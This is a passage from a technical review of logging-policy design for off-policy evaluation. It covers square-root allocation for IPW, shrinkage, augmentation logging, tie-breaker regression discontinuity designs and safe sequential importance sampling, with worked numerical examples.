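For IPW with rewards of 0 or 1, the part of the variance that depends on the logging policy is the sum of π_target(a)² · μ(a)/π_log(a), where μ(a) is the chance that action a succeeds. Moving a little probability to action a reduces this sum at a rate of π_target(a)² · μ(a)/π_log(a)². At the best design this rate has to be the same for every action, because otherwise moving some probability from one action to another would reduce the variance. Taking the square root gives

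π_log(a) = π_target(a) · √μ(a) / Σ_b π_target(b) · √μ(b)

This is a form of *Neyman allocation*, a 1934 rule for deciding how many people to survey in each group. For rewards other than 0 and 1, the average squared reward replaces μ, as Tucker and Joachims (2022) show in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*.

Douglas and colleagues give an example with two actions that succeed 90% and 10% of the time. If the target policy takes the better action 90% of the time, the best logging policy takes it 96% of the time. If the target takes it 10% of the time, the best logging policy takes it 25% of the time. In both cases, the variance per decision is 0.112, compared with 0.148 for running the target itself, so about three quarters as many decisions give the same accuracy. The logging policy also succeeds more often than the target, at 30% compared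 with 18% in the second case. Douglas and colleagues prove that this design never has a higher variance or a lower reward than running the target, provided the success rates it uses are correct.

Wan and colleagues also remark that the best logging probabilities are proportional to the target's probability times the average squared reward, apparently omitting the square root that should be taken of the average squared reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, logging without the root gives exactly the same variance as running the target, so it gains no accuracy.

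The square-root rule applies only to plain IPW. For the estimator that averages each action's rewards, only reward noise matters in large logs, so the best probabilities are proportional to the target's probability times the standard deviation of the reward. In the two-action example, both actions have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the best logging policy is the target itself. The estimator's variance is then 0.09 per decision, lower than plain IPW achieves with its best design. A doubly robust estimator with an accurate reward model behaves similarly. Because the best logging policy depends on the estimator, it makes sense to choose the estimator first.

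Douglas and colleagues don't limit the loss relative to the production policy. Their design earns at least as much as the target policy, but the target may be worse than the production policy. Engineers can add a limit by giving each action its minimum probability and then distributing the spare probability as in the comparison design, with π_target(a) · √μ(a) in place of |Δ(a)|.

### Several possible targets

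The engineers may know only that they will evaluate one of several candidates. To minimize the average variance, Douglas and colleagues replace the target's probability in the square-root rule with the square root of its average square over the candidates:

π_log(a) ∝ √(average of π_target(a)²) · √μ(a)

Suppose ten candidate policies are equally likely, and a situation offers two actions that are equally likely to succeed. Nine candidates always take action 1, and the tenth always takes action 2. The rule gives the actions weights of √0.9 and √0.1, which normalize to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Action 2 gets much more than a tenth because a candidate that depends on a rarely logged action has a very large variance. Logging action 2 a quarter of the time instead of a tenth reduces the main term of the average variance by 20%.

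Tucker and Joachims want a design that works well for whichever candidate is hardest to evaluate. They replace the target's probability for each action with the highest probability that any candidate gives it, which in this example means taking each action half the time. All ten candidates are then evaluated with the same accuracy, but the nine that are easier to evaluate get less accuracy than they would under the averaging rule. If any policy could be a candidate and the rewards are unknown, the method is to choose actions uniformly at random.

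Douglas and colleagues show that reward estimates help even if the engineers know nothing about the target policy. The worst-case variance is lowest if each action has probability μ/(c + μ²), where μ is the action's estimated mean reward and c is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two actions with success rates of 90% and 10%, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The worst-case variance per decision is then 0.39, compared with 0.99 for uniform choice, and the logging policy succeeds 70% of the time instead of 50%.

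### Noisy reward predictions

These designs can do badly if the reward predictions are wrong. If a model predicts that an action will almost never succeed, the controller will rarely try it, and any successes will have very large weights. In simulations with 1,000 actions and a target policy that chose evenly among 30 of them, Douglas and colleagues found that the square-root design was better or worse than running the target policy, depending on how noisy the predictions were.

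They recommend *shrinkage*, which moves each prediction towards the average prediction for that situation:

shrunken prediction = (1 − w) · prediction + w · average

The weight w is the share of the variation in the predictions that is noise. To estimate it, the engineers take earlier decisions that they didn't use to train the model and calculate

w = 1 − covariance(prediction, reward) / variance(prediction)

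If the variance of the predictions is 0.01 and their covariance with the rewards is 0.006, w is 0.4. With an average of 0.5, a prediction of 0.7 becomes 0.62. Estimating w from the training data would make it too small, because the model fits the noise in that data.

The formula assumes that the true success rates and the errors follow a normal distribution, but shrinkage also worked in a simulation where they didn't. The simulation had 1,000 situations and 1,000 actions, and the target chose with equal probability among the 100 actions with the highest predictions. At each noise level tested, the design with shrinkage gave a more accurate estimate than running the target, and earned more. A real log may be less helpful for choosing w. If it contains only the actions the production policy chooses most often, w reflects the model's errors on those actions, and the model may be much less accurate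 on the rest.

### Simpler rules for many actions

A company may not be able to calculate a separate optimal policy for each target, or may not want to deploy one. Douglas and colleagues therefore test three simpler rules, each with one setting that makes the policy more or less *greedy*, meaning more or less concentrated on the actions with the highest predicted rewards μ̂:

- *Top-k* chooses evenly among the k actions with the highest predictions.
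- *Softmax* makes each probability proportional to e^(αμ̂).
- *Power-normalized* makes each probability proportional to μ̂^d.

The table gives the root-mean-square error for the best setting of each rule in the simulation described earlier. The target in that simulation chose evenly among 200 of the best of 100,000 actions.

| Rule | 1,000 decisions | 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.0063 | 0.00023 |
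| Power-normalized | 0.0071 | 0.00023 |
| Softmax | 0.044 | 0.0016 |

Softmax had about seven times the error of top-k at both sizes, probably because it gives some probability even to actions with a predicted reward of zero. There are almost 100,000 of these, so the total is large. The power-normalized rule gives them almost no probability.

The ranking is more reliable than the comparison between log sizes. A hundred times as many decisions should reduce the error of an unbiased estimate to a tenth, but the power-normalized rule's error fell to about a thirtieth with d = 0.91 in both simulations. Something other than the number of decisions must have differed between them.

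The best k was close to the number of actions the target used, so engineers who know that number roughly can start there. If they don't know the target, Douglas and colleagues advise against being very greedy, because actions that the controller never tries cause lasting bias. The simulation was also favourable to greedy rules, since the target used only high-reward actions.

### Adding to an existing log

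Most companies already have a log, and Tucker and Joachims work out which new decisions would improve it most, a problem they call *augmentation logging*. The best design depends on how the engineers combine the old and new data. If they weight each row by the propensity under the policy that logged it, the old rows add a fixed amount to the variance, so the best design for the new rows is the same as if there were no old log.

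Tucker and Joachims use a *balanced estimator* instead. It divides the target's probability by the average propensity over the whole log:

π_balanced(a|x) = [N_old · π_old(a|x) + N_new · π_new(a|x)] / (N_old + N_new)

This never has a higher variance than the separate weights, and it lets new rows make up for gaps in the old log. The best new policy brings π_balanced as close as possible to the probabilities that would be best for a log collected from scratch. The old rows act like the minimum probabilities under a loss limit, because the engineers can only add to them.

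Suppose the old log has 1,000 decisions and the controller took the alternative in 10% of them. The target policy takes it half the time, and the average squared reward is the same for both actions. If the engineers can add 1,000 decisions, they should take the alternative in 90% of these, so that it makes up half of the combined log. If they ran the target policy instead, the alternative would make up only 30% of the combined log, and the main term of the variance would be 19% higher. If they can add only 250 decisions, they should take the alternative every time.

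This can lose many successes if the alternative is bad. If each use of the alternative loses 0.1 successes, the 1,000 new decisions lose about 90 successes, compared with 50 for running the target. Tucker and Joachims suggest that augmentation will tend to improve rewards because companies usually expect the target to be better than the old policy. When that expectation is wrong, collecting the new data loses more successes than a direct test would. Under a loss limit, the engineers have to apply the minimum probabilities to the new policy as well.

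Tucker and Joachims also prove that there is no upper limit on how much a single new row can reduce the variance. Suppose the target always takes an action that the old policy took with probability one in a million. After 1,000 decisions, the log probably contains no trials of that action, and any trial it did contain would have a weight of a million. If the engineers add one decision that is certain to take the action, that trial's weight is about 1,000, and the variance falls by a factor of about 1,000. But the estimate is still nearly useless, because it consists almost entirely of the reward from that one trial.

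A test of augmentation logging used Yahoo's front-page data, limited to visits with exactly 19 available articles. The target policy differed from the old one by moving 40% of the top article's probability to the second article. With 900 old rows and 100 new ones, augmentation logging produced much lower variance than using the target policy or uniform choice for the new rows, except when the old policy was close to uniform. When the target policy moved all of the top article's probability, it was nearly deterministic, and using it for the new rows worked as well as augmentation logging.

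In a test with three targets, 9,001 old rows and 999 new ones, augmentation logging was also better than dividing the new rows equally among the targets. A neural network trained in advance to approximate the best new policy usually did about as well as computing that policy afresh for each visit, which would help a site that has to respond quickly.

If users have changed since the old rows were logged, however, the balanced estimator's lower variance may hide a bias.

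### When to run the target itself

If the engineers want to know the value of one deterministic target, they should run it. Douglas et al. and Tucker and Joachims both prove that this minimizes the variance, because rows with any other action have a weight of zero. If the target chooses at random and the engineers know nothing about the rewards, running it also gives the lowest worst-case variance. With good reward estimates, the square-root design is more accurate for such a target, but a gain like the 24% reduction in the two-action example may not justify the extra engineering.

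A loss limit may rule out running the target policy all the time, but the engineers can still run it on a small share of decisions. In the earlier example with 10,000 decisions, sending 200 of them to the alternative causes the same loss and gives the same accuracy as choosing it with probability 0.02 and estimating with self-normalized IPW.

Dividing the randomization among several alternatives makes sense only if the engineers expect to evaluate other policies later. It is more useful when candidate policies change often or take months to build, and less useful when there is one finished candidate that the company would test live anyway.

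In a live test, engineers can get by with less data if they record what both policies would do in each situation. Suppose the production and target policies disagree in 10% of situations, where they succeed 70% and 60% of the time, and overall success rates are around 70%. In an even A/B test with N decisions, the difference between the two groups' success rates has a variance of about 0.84/N. If the engineers instead compare success rates only where the policies disagree, and multiply the difference by 0.1, the variance is about 0.09/N. They need roughly a ninth as many decisions for the same precision, because this leaves out the noise from situations where the policies agree. The method works only if each decision affects just its own reward. If rebooting a machine today makes it more likely to fail next week, the two groups may also differ where the policies agree, and the engineers have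 to compare the whole groups.

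## Randomizing only the close calls

A controller that acts when a score passes a threshold, like the one for Mercari's coupons, can randomize only the cases near it. In a *tie-breaker design*, the controller treats everyone whose score is clearly above the threshold and no one whose score is clearly below it, and tosses a coin for those in the middle. ("Treating" someone here means taking the action, whatever it is.)

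A tie-breaker design becomes a full randomized trial if the middle range includes everyone, and a strict threshold if the range is empty. With a strict threshold, engineers have to rely on a regression discontinuity analysis of the cases near the cutoff. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced this method in 1960, and according to *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023), they justified it as a substitute for an experiment that randomizes people near the cutoff, which is the experiment a tie-breaker design runs. Owen and Varian's *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2020) mentions a study of student aid in Nebraska in which the top-ranked applicants received aid, the bottom group didn't, and a lottery decided for the rest.

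### How much a coin toss in the middle helps

Owen and Varian rank the subjects and spread their scores x evenly from −1 to 1. The threshold is 0, so half of the subjects get the treatment, and the controller tosses a coin for scores between −Δ and Δ. Δ is then also the share of subjects whose treatment is random. They assume that the outcome follows

Y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + β₃xz + noise

where z is 1 for treated subjects and −1 for the others. This gives one straight line for treated subjects and another for untreated ones. The gap between the lines, 2(β₂ + β₃x), is the effect of the treatment at score x.

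Suppose the treatment is a coupon that costs a shop $2, and β₂ and β₃ are both $1. The coupon brings in nothing from the customer with the lowest score, $2 from a customer at the threshold and $4 from the customer with the highest score, so it is profitable only above the threshold.

The most important coefficient is β₃, which measures how quickly the effect rises with the score. The precision of its estimate depends on φ, the average of xz:

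1. A regression estimates β₃ from the variation in xz that the other terms don't account for. Because the design is symmetric around 0, xz is uncorrelated with x and z, so all of its variation counts. The variance of the estimate is the noise variance divided by N times the variance of xz.
2. Since z² is always 1, the average of (xz)² is the average of x², which is 1/3. The variance of xz is therefore 1/3 − φ².
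3. Outside the middle range, treated subjects have positive scores and untreated ones negative scores, so xz equals the size of x. Inside it, the coin tosses cancel out on average. This gives φ = (1 − Δ²)/2.

With a strict threshold, φ is 1/2 and the variance of xz is 1/12. In a full trial, φ is 0 and the variance is 1/3, so the strict threshold needs four times as many subjects for the same precision. If the controller randomizes the middle half, φ is 3/8 and the variance is about 0.193, so it needs 1.73 times as many subjects as a full trial.

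The short-term gain also depends on φ. Scores average 0 and half of the subjects get the treatment, so the average outcome is β₀ + β₃φ, which is β₃φ higher than under random assignment. For the coupons, this gain is 50 cents per subject with a strict threshold and 37.5 cents, or 75% as much, with the middle half randomized.

| Share randomized | Subjects needed, relative to a full trial | Short-term gain kept |
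|---|---|---|
| None (strict threshold) | 4 | 100% |
| Middle quarter | 2.93 | 94% |
| Middle half | 1.73 | 75% |
| Middle three quarters | 1.17 | 44% |
| Everyone (full trial) | 1 | 0% |

These figures agree with Owen and Varian's formula for efficiency relative to a strict threshold, 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²). The formula gives 4 for a full trial (Δ = 1) and 2.31 for Δ = 1/2, so randomizing the middle half needs 4/2.31 = 1.73 times as many subjects as a full trial. The same ratios hold for the estimated effect at any score. If scores follow a bell curve instead, a strict threshold needs 2.75 times as many subjects as a full trial, while randomizing the middle half needs about 1.7 times as many and keeps 80% of the gain.

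The loss grows with the square of Δ because a wider range adds subjects for whom a wrong decision loses more. Withholding the coupon loses 20 cents for a customer with a score of 0.1 and $1 for a customer with a score of 0.5.

The best Δ is √(1 − β₃/λ), where λ is the value of more precise estimates for later decisions. If λ is no larger than β₃, the strict threshold is best. Owen and Varian acknowledge that λ is hard to know, so they suggest choosing the smallest range that gives a set share of a full trial's precision. To get half of that precision, the controller has to randomize the middle 43%, which keeps 82% of the gain.

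### A half in the middle or two percent everywhere

Owen and Varian also considered raising the treatment probability gradually with the score. They found no advantage when half the subjects get the treatment and the probabilities are symmetric around the threshold, because precision and gain then both depend only on φ.

One controller could toss a coin for the middle fifth of customers, while another follows the strict threshold but does the opposite for a random 2% of all customers. Both have φ = 0.48, so they lose the same amount and estimate β₃ equally well, and it doesn't matter which the shop uses if the two-line model is right.

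It matters a lot for off-policy evaluation without that model. Suppose the log covers 10,000 customers, and the shop wants to evaluate a threshold of 0.2. The shop needs to know what customers with scores between 0 and 0.2 do without a coupon. Of the 1,000 customers in that range, about 500 have no coupon under the tie-breaker design, compared with about 20 under the other. If the shop instead wants to stop sending coupons to the top tenth, perhaps because they would buy anyway, the tie-breaker log contains no customers in that group without a coupon, and the other log again has about 20.

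Owen and Varian mention a compromise that gives everyone below the middle range a small probability ε of treatment and everyone above it a probability of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01 and the middle half randomized, the share of the gain kept falls only from 75% to 73.5%. The log then has overlap for every policy, but some importance weights reach 100.

A company often cannot treat anywhere near half of its customers. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (Li and Owen, 2022) shows that treatment probabilities of 0, 50% and 100% are then no longer the best choice. If the probability must never fall as the score rises, two levels are always enough for an optimal design. The table gives the paper's results when 15% of subjects get the treatment.

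| Design | Short-term gain kept | Variance of the β₃ estimate × N |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the top 15% | 100% | 223 |
| Treat the top 10%, toss a coin for the next 10% | 98% | 138 |
| Treat the top 14.7%, and everyone else with probability 0.34% | 98% | 55 |

The two-level design treats only about 29 low-scoring subjects in 10,000, but they are spread over the whole range, and two points far apart determine a straight line more precisely than two close together. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the line is straight. If analysts doubt that assumption and use only the top 30% of scores, about five of those 29 subjects remain. The coin-toss design treats half of the subjects in that range and is still 1.63 times as efficient as the strict threshold.

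Li and Owen also applied their method to Head Start, a US programme for low-income children, which in 1965 gave the 300 poorest counties extra help with grant applications. They calculated that, compared with a two-level design that kept about 96% of the gain, confidence intervals for β₃ would be 62% wider under the strict threshold and 29% wider if about 150 counties in the middle were randomized.

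### Curved responses

A strict threshold becomes much less reliable if the two lines may curve. Under Owen and Varian's formulas for quadratic curves, it still needs four times as many subjects as a full trial to estimate the effect at the threshold, but it needs 49 times as many at the highest score. Randomizing the middle half reduces these multiples to 1.01 and 5.3.

Kluger and Owen's *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2022) drops the assumption of a fixed shape and fits lines only to scores near the threshold. In large samples, regression discontinuity needs about 2.8 times as many subjects as a tie-breaker design to estimate the effect at the threshold equally well, even though the threshold is the only score where regression discontinuity can estimate the effect. With a strict threshold, each line is estimated at the end of its data, where there are observations on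 only one side. Randomizing near the threshold provides treated and untreated subjects on both sides. It also lets analysts estimate the effect at any score in the randomized range, and the average over that range.

Kluger and Owen tested this on the uneven scores of a real data set, using 711 Israeli schools. Classes there can't exceed 40 pupils, so a year group of 41 has to split. For each width of the middle range, they simulated 1,000 random assignments of schools and calculated the precision from the enrolment figures, without needing to simulate test scores. Precision rose steadily with the width, much as the theory predicts. The regression discontinuity estimate from the real data, based on schools within about seven pupils of the cutoff, had a 95% interval from −1.5 to 9.2 points. By their formula, randomizing all of those schools would have made that interval half as wide.

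If the local fit extends beyond the randomized range, it mixes random and deterministic decisions. Kluger and Owen warn that outcomes might jump at the edge of that range, for example if a hospital also gives extra monitoring to all patients above it.

### Scores with several inputs

Most controllers base their scores on many variables. Morrison and Owen (2022), in *Optimality in Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs*, use a weighted sum of them as the score and choose each subject's treatment probability with an optimization program. The program maximizes the expected information about how the treatment effect depends on all the variables. Engineers can constrain the probabilities to stay within a budget, never fall as the score rises, and keep a given share of the short-term gain.

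Morrison and Owen tried this on the records of 200 emergency patients, with vital signs as the inputs and intensive care as the treatment. They required that 20% of patients get a bed and that the design keep at least 70% of the maximum gain. The records had no outcomes, so Morrison and Owen based the score on staff's severity ratings and assumed that sicker patients benefit more. The results therefore illustrate the method but provide no evidence about intensive care. The software became slow with more than a few hundred patients if the probability of treatment had to rise with the score.

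### Policies beyond the middle range

The coin tosses provide overlap for any policy that changes decisions only in the middle range, such as one that moves the threshold modestly or one that uses another variable to decide the close cases. A strict threshold supports only very slight moves, and the estimate can be imprecise even in a large log if few cases are near the cutoff, as with Mercari's coupons. Estimates from a tie-breaker design can also be imprecise if few people fall in its middle range.

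Evaluating a policy that changes the treatment of extreme cases requires extrapolation. In the coupon example with the middle half randomized, the shop would find that the effect rises from $1 at a score of −0.5 to $3 at 0.5. Extending that trend in a straight line gives $4 at the top score. If the most loyal customers would buy anyway, the true effect there might be zero, and the shop couldn't learn this from the log because all of them got coupons.

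*Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) extrapolates by assuming that the effect changes linearly with the score. In one of its two applications, the effect seemed the same away from the cutoff, and in the other it varied. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) gives bounds instead, but notes that using them to predict the result of moving the threshold also requires assuming that the move itself doesn't change how people at a given score would do with or without treatment.

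That assumption can fail when people know about the threshold. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in Malawi that offered some students about $10 for scoring in the top 15% on an exam. For students at the cutoff, winning the money seemed to improve the next year's test scores, but the offer itself lowered them by more than twice as much, perhaps because students found the target discouraging. Separating the two effects required an assumption about how students would have ranked without the offer, so the estimated sizes are less certain than they would be from random assignment alone. Tossing a coin for students near the cutoff would have measured only the benefit of winning. Detecting the discouragement requires randomizing the threshold or the offer itself. This concern applies to scholarships and loyalty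 schemes, but hardly to a controller that reboots servers.

### Close scores and real harm

The small loss from a tie-breaker design depends on the score being a good guide to who benefits. If the shop's score predicts how much customers will spend, rather than how much more they will spend with a coupon, the decision may matter as much for customers near the threshold as for anyone else. A coin toss also breaks the worst-case rule for a 2% loss limit, so engineers with such a limit need evidence that the decision makes little difference near the threshold.

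Even a good score only predicts averages. Suppose a drug gives half of the patients at the threshold ten more healthy days and takes ten away from the other half. The average effect is zero, so a coin toss does no worse on average than the strict threshold, but the drug changes every patient's outcome by ten days. If a doctor can tell the two groups apart from something the score leaves out, randomizing harms some patients the doctor would have treated correctly. A close score therefore doesn't establish *equipoise*, the genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better that doctors look for before a trial.

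Scarcity creates a different problem. Morrison and Owen suggest randomizing intensive care among patients of intermediate severity, and argue that this would minimize the ethical concerns because the patients are similar. But a hospital may set its threshold where the beds run out, so patients on both sides might benefit greatly from a bed. Choosing between two patients with nearly the same score makes little difference to the average outcome, but the one who doesn't get the bed could die as a result.

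## Controllers whose decisions follow one another

In the examples so far, each decision affected only its own reward, but in many controllers a decision also changes the conditions for later ones. For example, a datacenter's cooling system might decide every five minutes whether to run its chiller at full or reduced power. Reduced power saves electricity but leaves the room warmer for the next decision.

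When each decision affects the conditions for the next, weighting single decisions gives the wrong answer. Suppose the logging policy reduces cooling power 10% of the time. The room is nearly always cool when it does so, but a target policy that always reduces power would soon be running in a hot room. The importance weight for a single decision corrects for how often the controller reduces power but not for how warm the room is, so the estimate would be too optimistic.

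Engineers can instead weight whole *trajectories*. A trajectory is one run of situations, actions and rewards, such as a day of cooling. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, and its *horizon*, T, is the number of steps. The policy value is now the average return.

### Weights that multiply

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each action, and the probability of each change in the situation. The second kind is the same whichever policy runs, so it cancels when we divide the target's probability by the logging policy's. The importance weight of a trajectory is therefore

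w = ∏_{t=1..T} π_target(a_t|x_t) / π_log(a_t|x_t)

Multiplying each return by this weight and averaging gives an unbiased estimate, provided there is overlap at every step.

Suppose the target policy is deterministic and the logging policy takes the target's action 80% of the time. A matching step has a weight of 1.25 and any other step has a weight of 0, so the squared weight averages 0.8 × 1.25² = 1.25 per step. The average squared weight of a whole trajectory is 1.25²⁰, or about 87, over twenty steps and about 5 billion over a hundred. Out of 10,000 twenty-step trajectories, about 115 match the target at every step. With a hundred steps, engineers would need about 5 billion trajectories to expect one match. The squared weight grows just as fast if the target randomly chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and the logging policy chooses each with probability 0.5, because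 it again averages 1.25 per step.

In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) note that self-normalizing the weights often reduces the variance but in general doesn't stop its exponential growth. Cutting trajectories short does stop that growth, but it introduces a bias that is hard to control.

### Ways to avoid the full product

*Per-decision weighting* multiplies the reward at step t by the product of only the weights up to step t, because later actions can't change that reward. In the example, the average squared weight is 1.25 for the first reward and 9.3 for the tenth, but still 87 for the twentieth.

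Per-decision weighting usually improves the estimate, but it can also make it worse. Suppose every trajectory earns 1 at the first step, where there is no choice. At the second step the logging policy chooses with equal probability between action A, which earns 0, and action B, which earns 1. The target policy takes A two thirds of the time, so its value is 4/3, and the weights are 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B. Weighting whole returns gives 4/3 × 1 after A and 2/3 × 2 after B, both of which equal the true value. Per-decision weighting leaves the first reward unweighted and gives 1 after A and 5/3 after B. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, explain that the weighted rewards of different steps are correlated, so shortening the products of weights can remove errors that would have cancelled out. They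 expect per-decision weighting to help when the target is close to the best policy, because trajectories with large weights then tend to have high rewards.

*State-distribution weighting* weights each reward by how often the target policy would reach that situation and take that action, divided by how often the logging policy does, so it needs no product of ratios across steps. Liu, Tang and colleagues give the example of a ring of positions. Suppose the logging policy steps clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy steps anticlockwise 80% of the time. Both visit every position equally often, so the weight is the ratio for the current action. Its square averages 3.25, while the square of the trajectory weight, which multiplies the ratios over all steps, averages about 17 billion after twenty steps.

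The ratio of visits is usually unknown and has to be estimated from the log. In the long run, a policy must arrive in each situation as often as it makes a decision there. Engineers can test a proposed set of ratios by using them to reweight the logged transitions and checking whether this balance holds. The method searches for the ratios that violate the balance least, measured with the test function that makes the violation largest.

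Weighting by state distributions requires the *Markov assumption*, that what happens next depends only on the recorded situation and the action. If the log records air temperature but not the heat stored in the walls, two situations that look the same in the log may develop differently. Even correct state-distribution ratios don't guarantee a better estimate. In a two-step example from Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, the variance is 0.23 with trajectory weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with state-distribution weights. But they also prove that as the number of steps T increases, the variance with trajectory weights grows exponentially under mild conditions, while the variance with the other two grows no faster than T² under further conditions.

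A *fitted value model* extends the direct method by predicting the total remaining reward after each action, assuming the target makes all later decisions. Engineers can fit it backwards, starting with the last step's rewards. At each earlier step, they fit it to that step's reward plus the prediction for the next situation, so an error at a late step affects the predictions for every earlier step. A doubly robust version adds weighted corrections at each step, but the weights are again products across steps.

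| Method | Weight on the reward at step t | What it assumes besides overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory weighting | Product over all T steps | Nothing more |
| Per-decision weighting | Product over steps 1 to t | Actions don't affect earlier rewards |
| State-distribution weighting | Ratio of how often the two policies reach that situation and action | The Markov assumption, and accurate ratios |
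| Fitted value model | None | The Markov assumption, and accurate predictions where the target would go |

### Searching for a better logging policy

Choosing the logging policy well matters more here than for single decisions because long products of weights are so sensitive to it. Logging with the target policy makes every weight 1 but, as with single decisions, logging with another policy can give a more accurate estimate. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can happen when the target's return depends on an action it rarely takes.

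Suppose the target policy has a 1% chance of taking an unusual route that earns 100, and otherwise earns 1. Its value is 1.99. If engineers run it a hundred times, there is a 37% chance that they never see the unusual route and estimate the value as 1. If a logging policy chooses each route with probability 50%, the importance weights are 0.02 for the unusual route and 1.98 for the other. Each trajectory then contributes either 2 or 1.98, so even a single trajectory gives an estimate within 0.01 of the true value.

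In general, the ideal is to make each trajectory's probability proportional to its probability under the target times the size of its return. If all returns are positive and the environment is deterministic, every weighted return then equals the target's value and the variance is zero. Engineers can't calculate this policy because they would need to know the answer already. *Behaviour policy search* approaches it by trial and error:

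1. Run the target for a batch of trajectories.
2. Square the weighted return of each trajectory.
3. Adjust the policy to make the actions in each trajectory more likely, in proportion to that square.
4. Run the adjusted policy for the next batch, and repeat.

The final estimate uses all the trajectories, each weighted according to the policy that produced it. In a longer version with the same title, Hanna, Chandak and colleagues (2024) prove that the estimate stays unbiased even though each policy depends on earlier results. They also note that the standard bound they use on the error gets looser when the policy changes, because it depends on the largest possible weighted return, which can grow while the variance falls.

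The 2017 experiments used a small grid in which a simulated agent moves from square to square. With a partly trained target policy, estimates from 100 trajectories of the policy found by the search had a mean squared error 85% lower than estimates from 100 trajectories of the target itself. The reduction was 31% for a fully trained target, whose returns varied much less. Searching also helped on two simulated balancing and swinging tasks, though only slightly on one. Too large an adjustment during the search can produce a worse policy.

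Changing the logging policy helps little if the target policy is deterministic or close to uniform, or if rewards hardly depend on the action. It doesn't help at all if the variance comes from the environment, such as from a random event that multiplies rewards by 1,000 whatever the controller does.

The method favours trajectories with large returns, whether gains or losses, which is a more serious problem for a deployed controller. If the unusual route in the example earned −100, choosing between the routes by coin toss would reduce the variance by 96%, but the controller would cause the loss in half of its trajectories instead of one in a hundred.

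### A limit on expected cost at every step

The worst-case rule for single decisions gives much less protection over a long sequence. A controller that keeps at least 98% of its production probability for each action loses at most 2% of its reward on a single decision. Over a hundred linked decisions, one departure might ruin everything that follows, so the guarantee falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13% of the production policy's reward. To guarantee 98% of the total, the controller could randomize each decision with a probability of only about 0.02%.

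Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate the cost of what would follow. They record a cost separately from the reward, such as wear on a machine, and require in every situation x and at every step that

expected remaining cost under the logging policy ≤ (1 + ε) · expected remaining cost under the target

The limit on the logging policy's cost is based on the target policy's cost, so if the target has three times the cost of the production policy, the logging policy can too. A solution always exists because the target itself meets the limit. Engineers could base the limit on the production policy's cost instead, but the target might then exceed it, and they would lose the guarantee that the design is at least as accurate as running the target.

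The paper proves that, for any ε ≥ 0, the best policy within this limit gives an unbiased per-decision estimate, with variance no higher than from running the target policy for the same number of trajectories. It also proves that this policy's expected total cost is at most 1 + ε times the target's.

To find the policy, the method works backwards from the last step. In each situation it minimizes

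Σ_a π_target(a|x)² · m(x,a) / π_log(a|x)

subject to the cost limit, where m(x,a) is the average squared weighted return from that action onwards. Without the limit, the solution would be the square-root rule for single decisions, with m in place of the squared reward. At the last step, m is just the squared reward. At earlier steps it is

m(x,a) = 2qr − r² + average of [π_target(a′|x′) / π_log(a′|x′)] · m(x′,a′)

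where r is the reward, q is the target's expected remaining reward including r, x′ is the next situation, and a′ is an action the target would take there. Engineers can estimate all of this from an earlier log. They need only separate records of a step, its situation, action, reward and cost, and the situation that followed. The records can come from several unknown policies and don't have to form complete trajectories.

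The guarantees depend on these estimates being right. An old log with few examples of high-cost actions could lead to an underestimate of a dangerous policy's cost. Chen, Liu and Zhang recommend running the target if the log is too small. The limit applies to average cost, so it also allows an occasional trajectory with a very high cost.

With ε = 0, the method's trajectories cost about 14% less than the target's in a simulated grid with 1,000 situations, and about 15% less in one with 27,000. Minimizing variance without a limit made trajectories cost about 60% more than the target's. For simulated robot tasks, the table shows the total cost of reaching the accuracy that the target reaches at a cost of 1,000.

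| Task | Design with the cost limit | Design without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 746 | 1,136 |
| Hopper | 552 | 824 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 681 | 1,014 |
| Inverted pendulum | 425 | 615 |
| Walker | 694 | 1,031 |

On three of the five tasks, the unconstrained design cost more than running the target. For the grids, the paper gives total costs of 425 with the limit and 880 without it. These totals don't quite fit the paper's finding that the unconstrained design is slightly more accurate per trajectory, because dividing them by the cost per trajectory gives about 500 trajectories with the limit and 550 without it.

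### A safety budget across trajectories

Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, compare the logging policy with the production policy instead. Each trajectory has a safety score, where higher is better, and the total expected score must stay above 1 − α times what the production policy would have scored. As in the conservative bandits of Wu and colleagues, the controller keeps a budget:

budget = sum of the lowest plausible scores of the policies run so far − (1 − α) × the production policy's total

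If the budget is negative, the controller runs the production policy. Otherwise, it runs an exploratory policy for up to the first √K of K trajectories to learn which actions are safe, then runs the policy it estimates will give the most accurate evaluation.

The rule checks the budget before a trajectory but not what it will be afterwards. The budget starts at zero, so the controller may explore on its first trajectory and fall below the limit. The paper's theorem bounds how often the budget is negative but doesn't rule it out. Wu and colleagues' algorithm is stricter because it checks the lowest plausible budget before acting.

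SaVeR evaluates the target with a fitted model, so it needs the most data where rewards are noisy. It aims to take each action in proportion to

π_target(a|x) · √(reward variance + variance contributed by the situations that follow)

Suppose the target takes two actions equally often, both with a reward variance of 1, and the second leads to situations that add a further 9 to the variance. The controller should take the second action 76% of the time. To maintain these proportions, it always picks the action furthest behind its share. This avoids accidental runs of unsafe actions but, as with conservative UCB, leaves no useful propensities for evaluating other policies.

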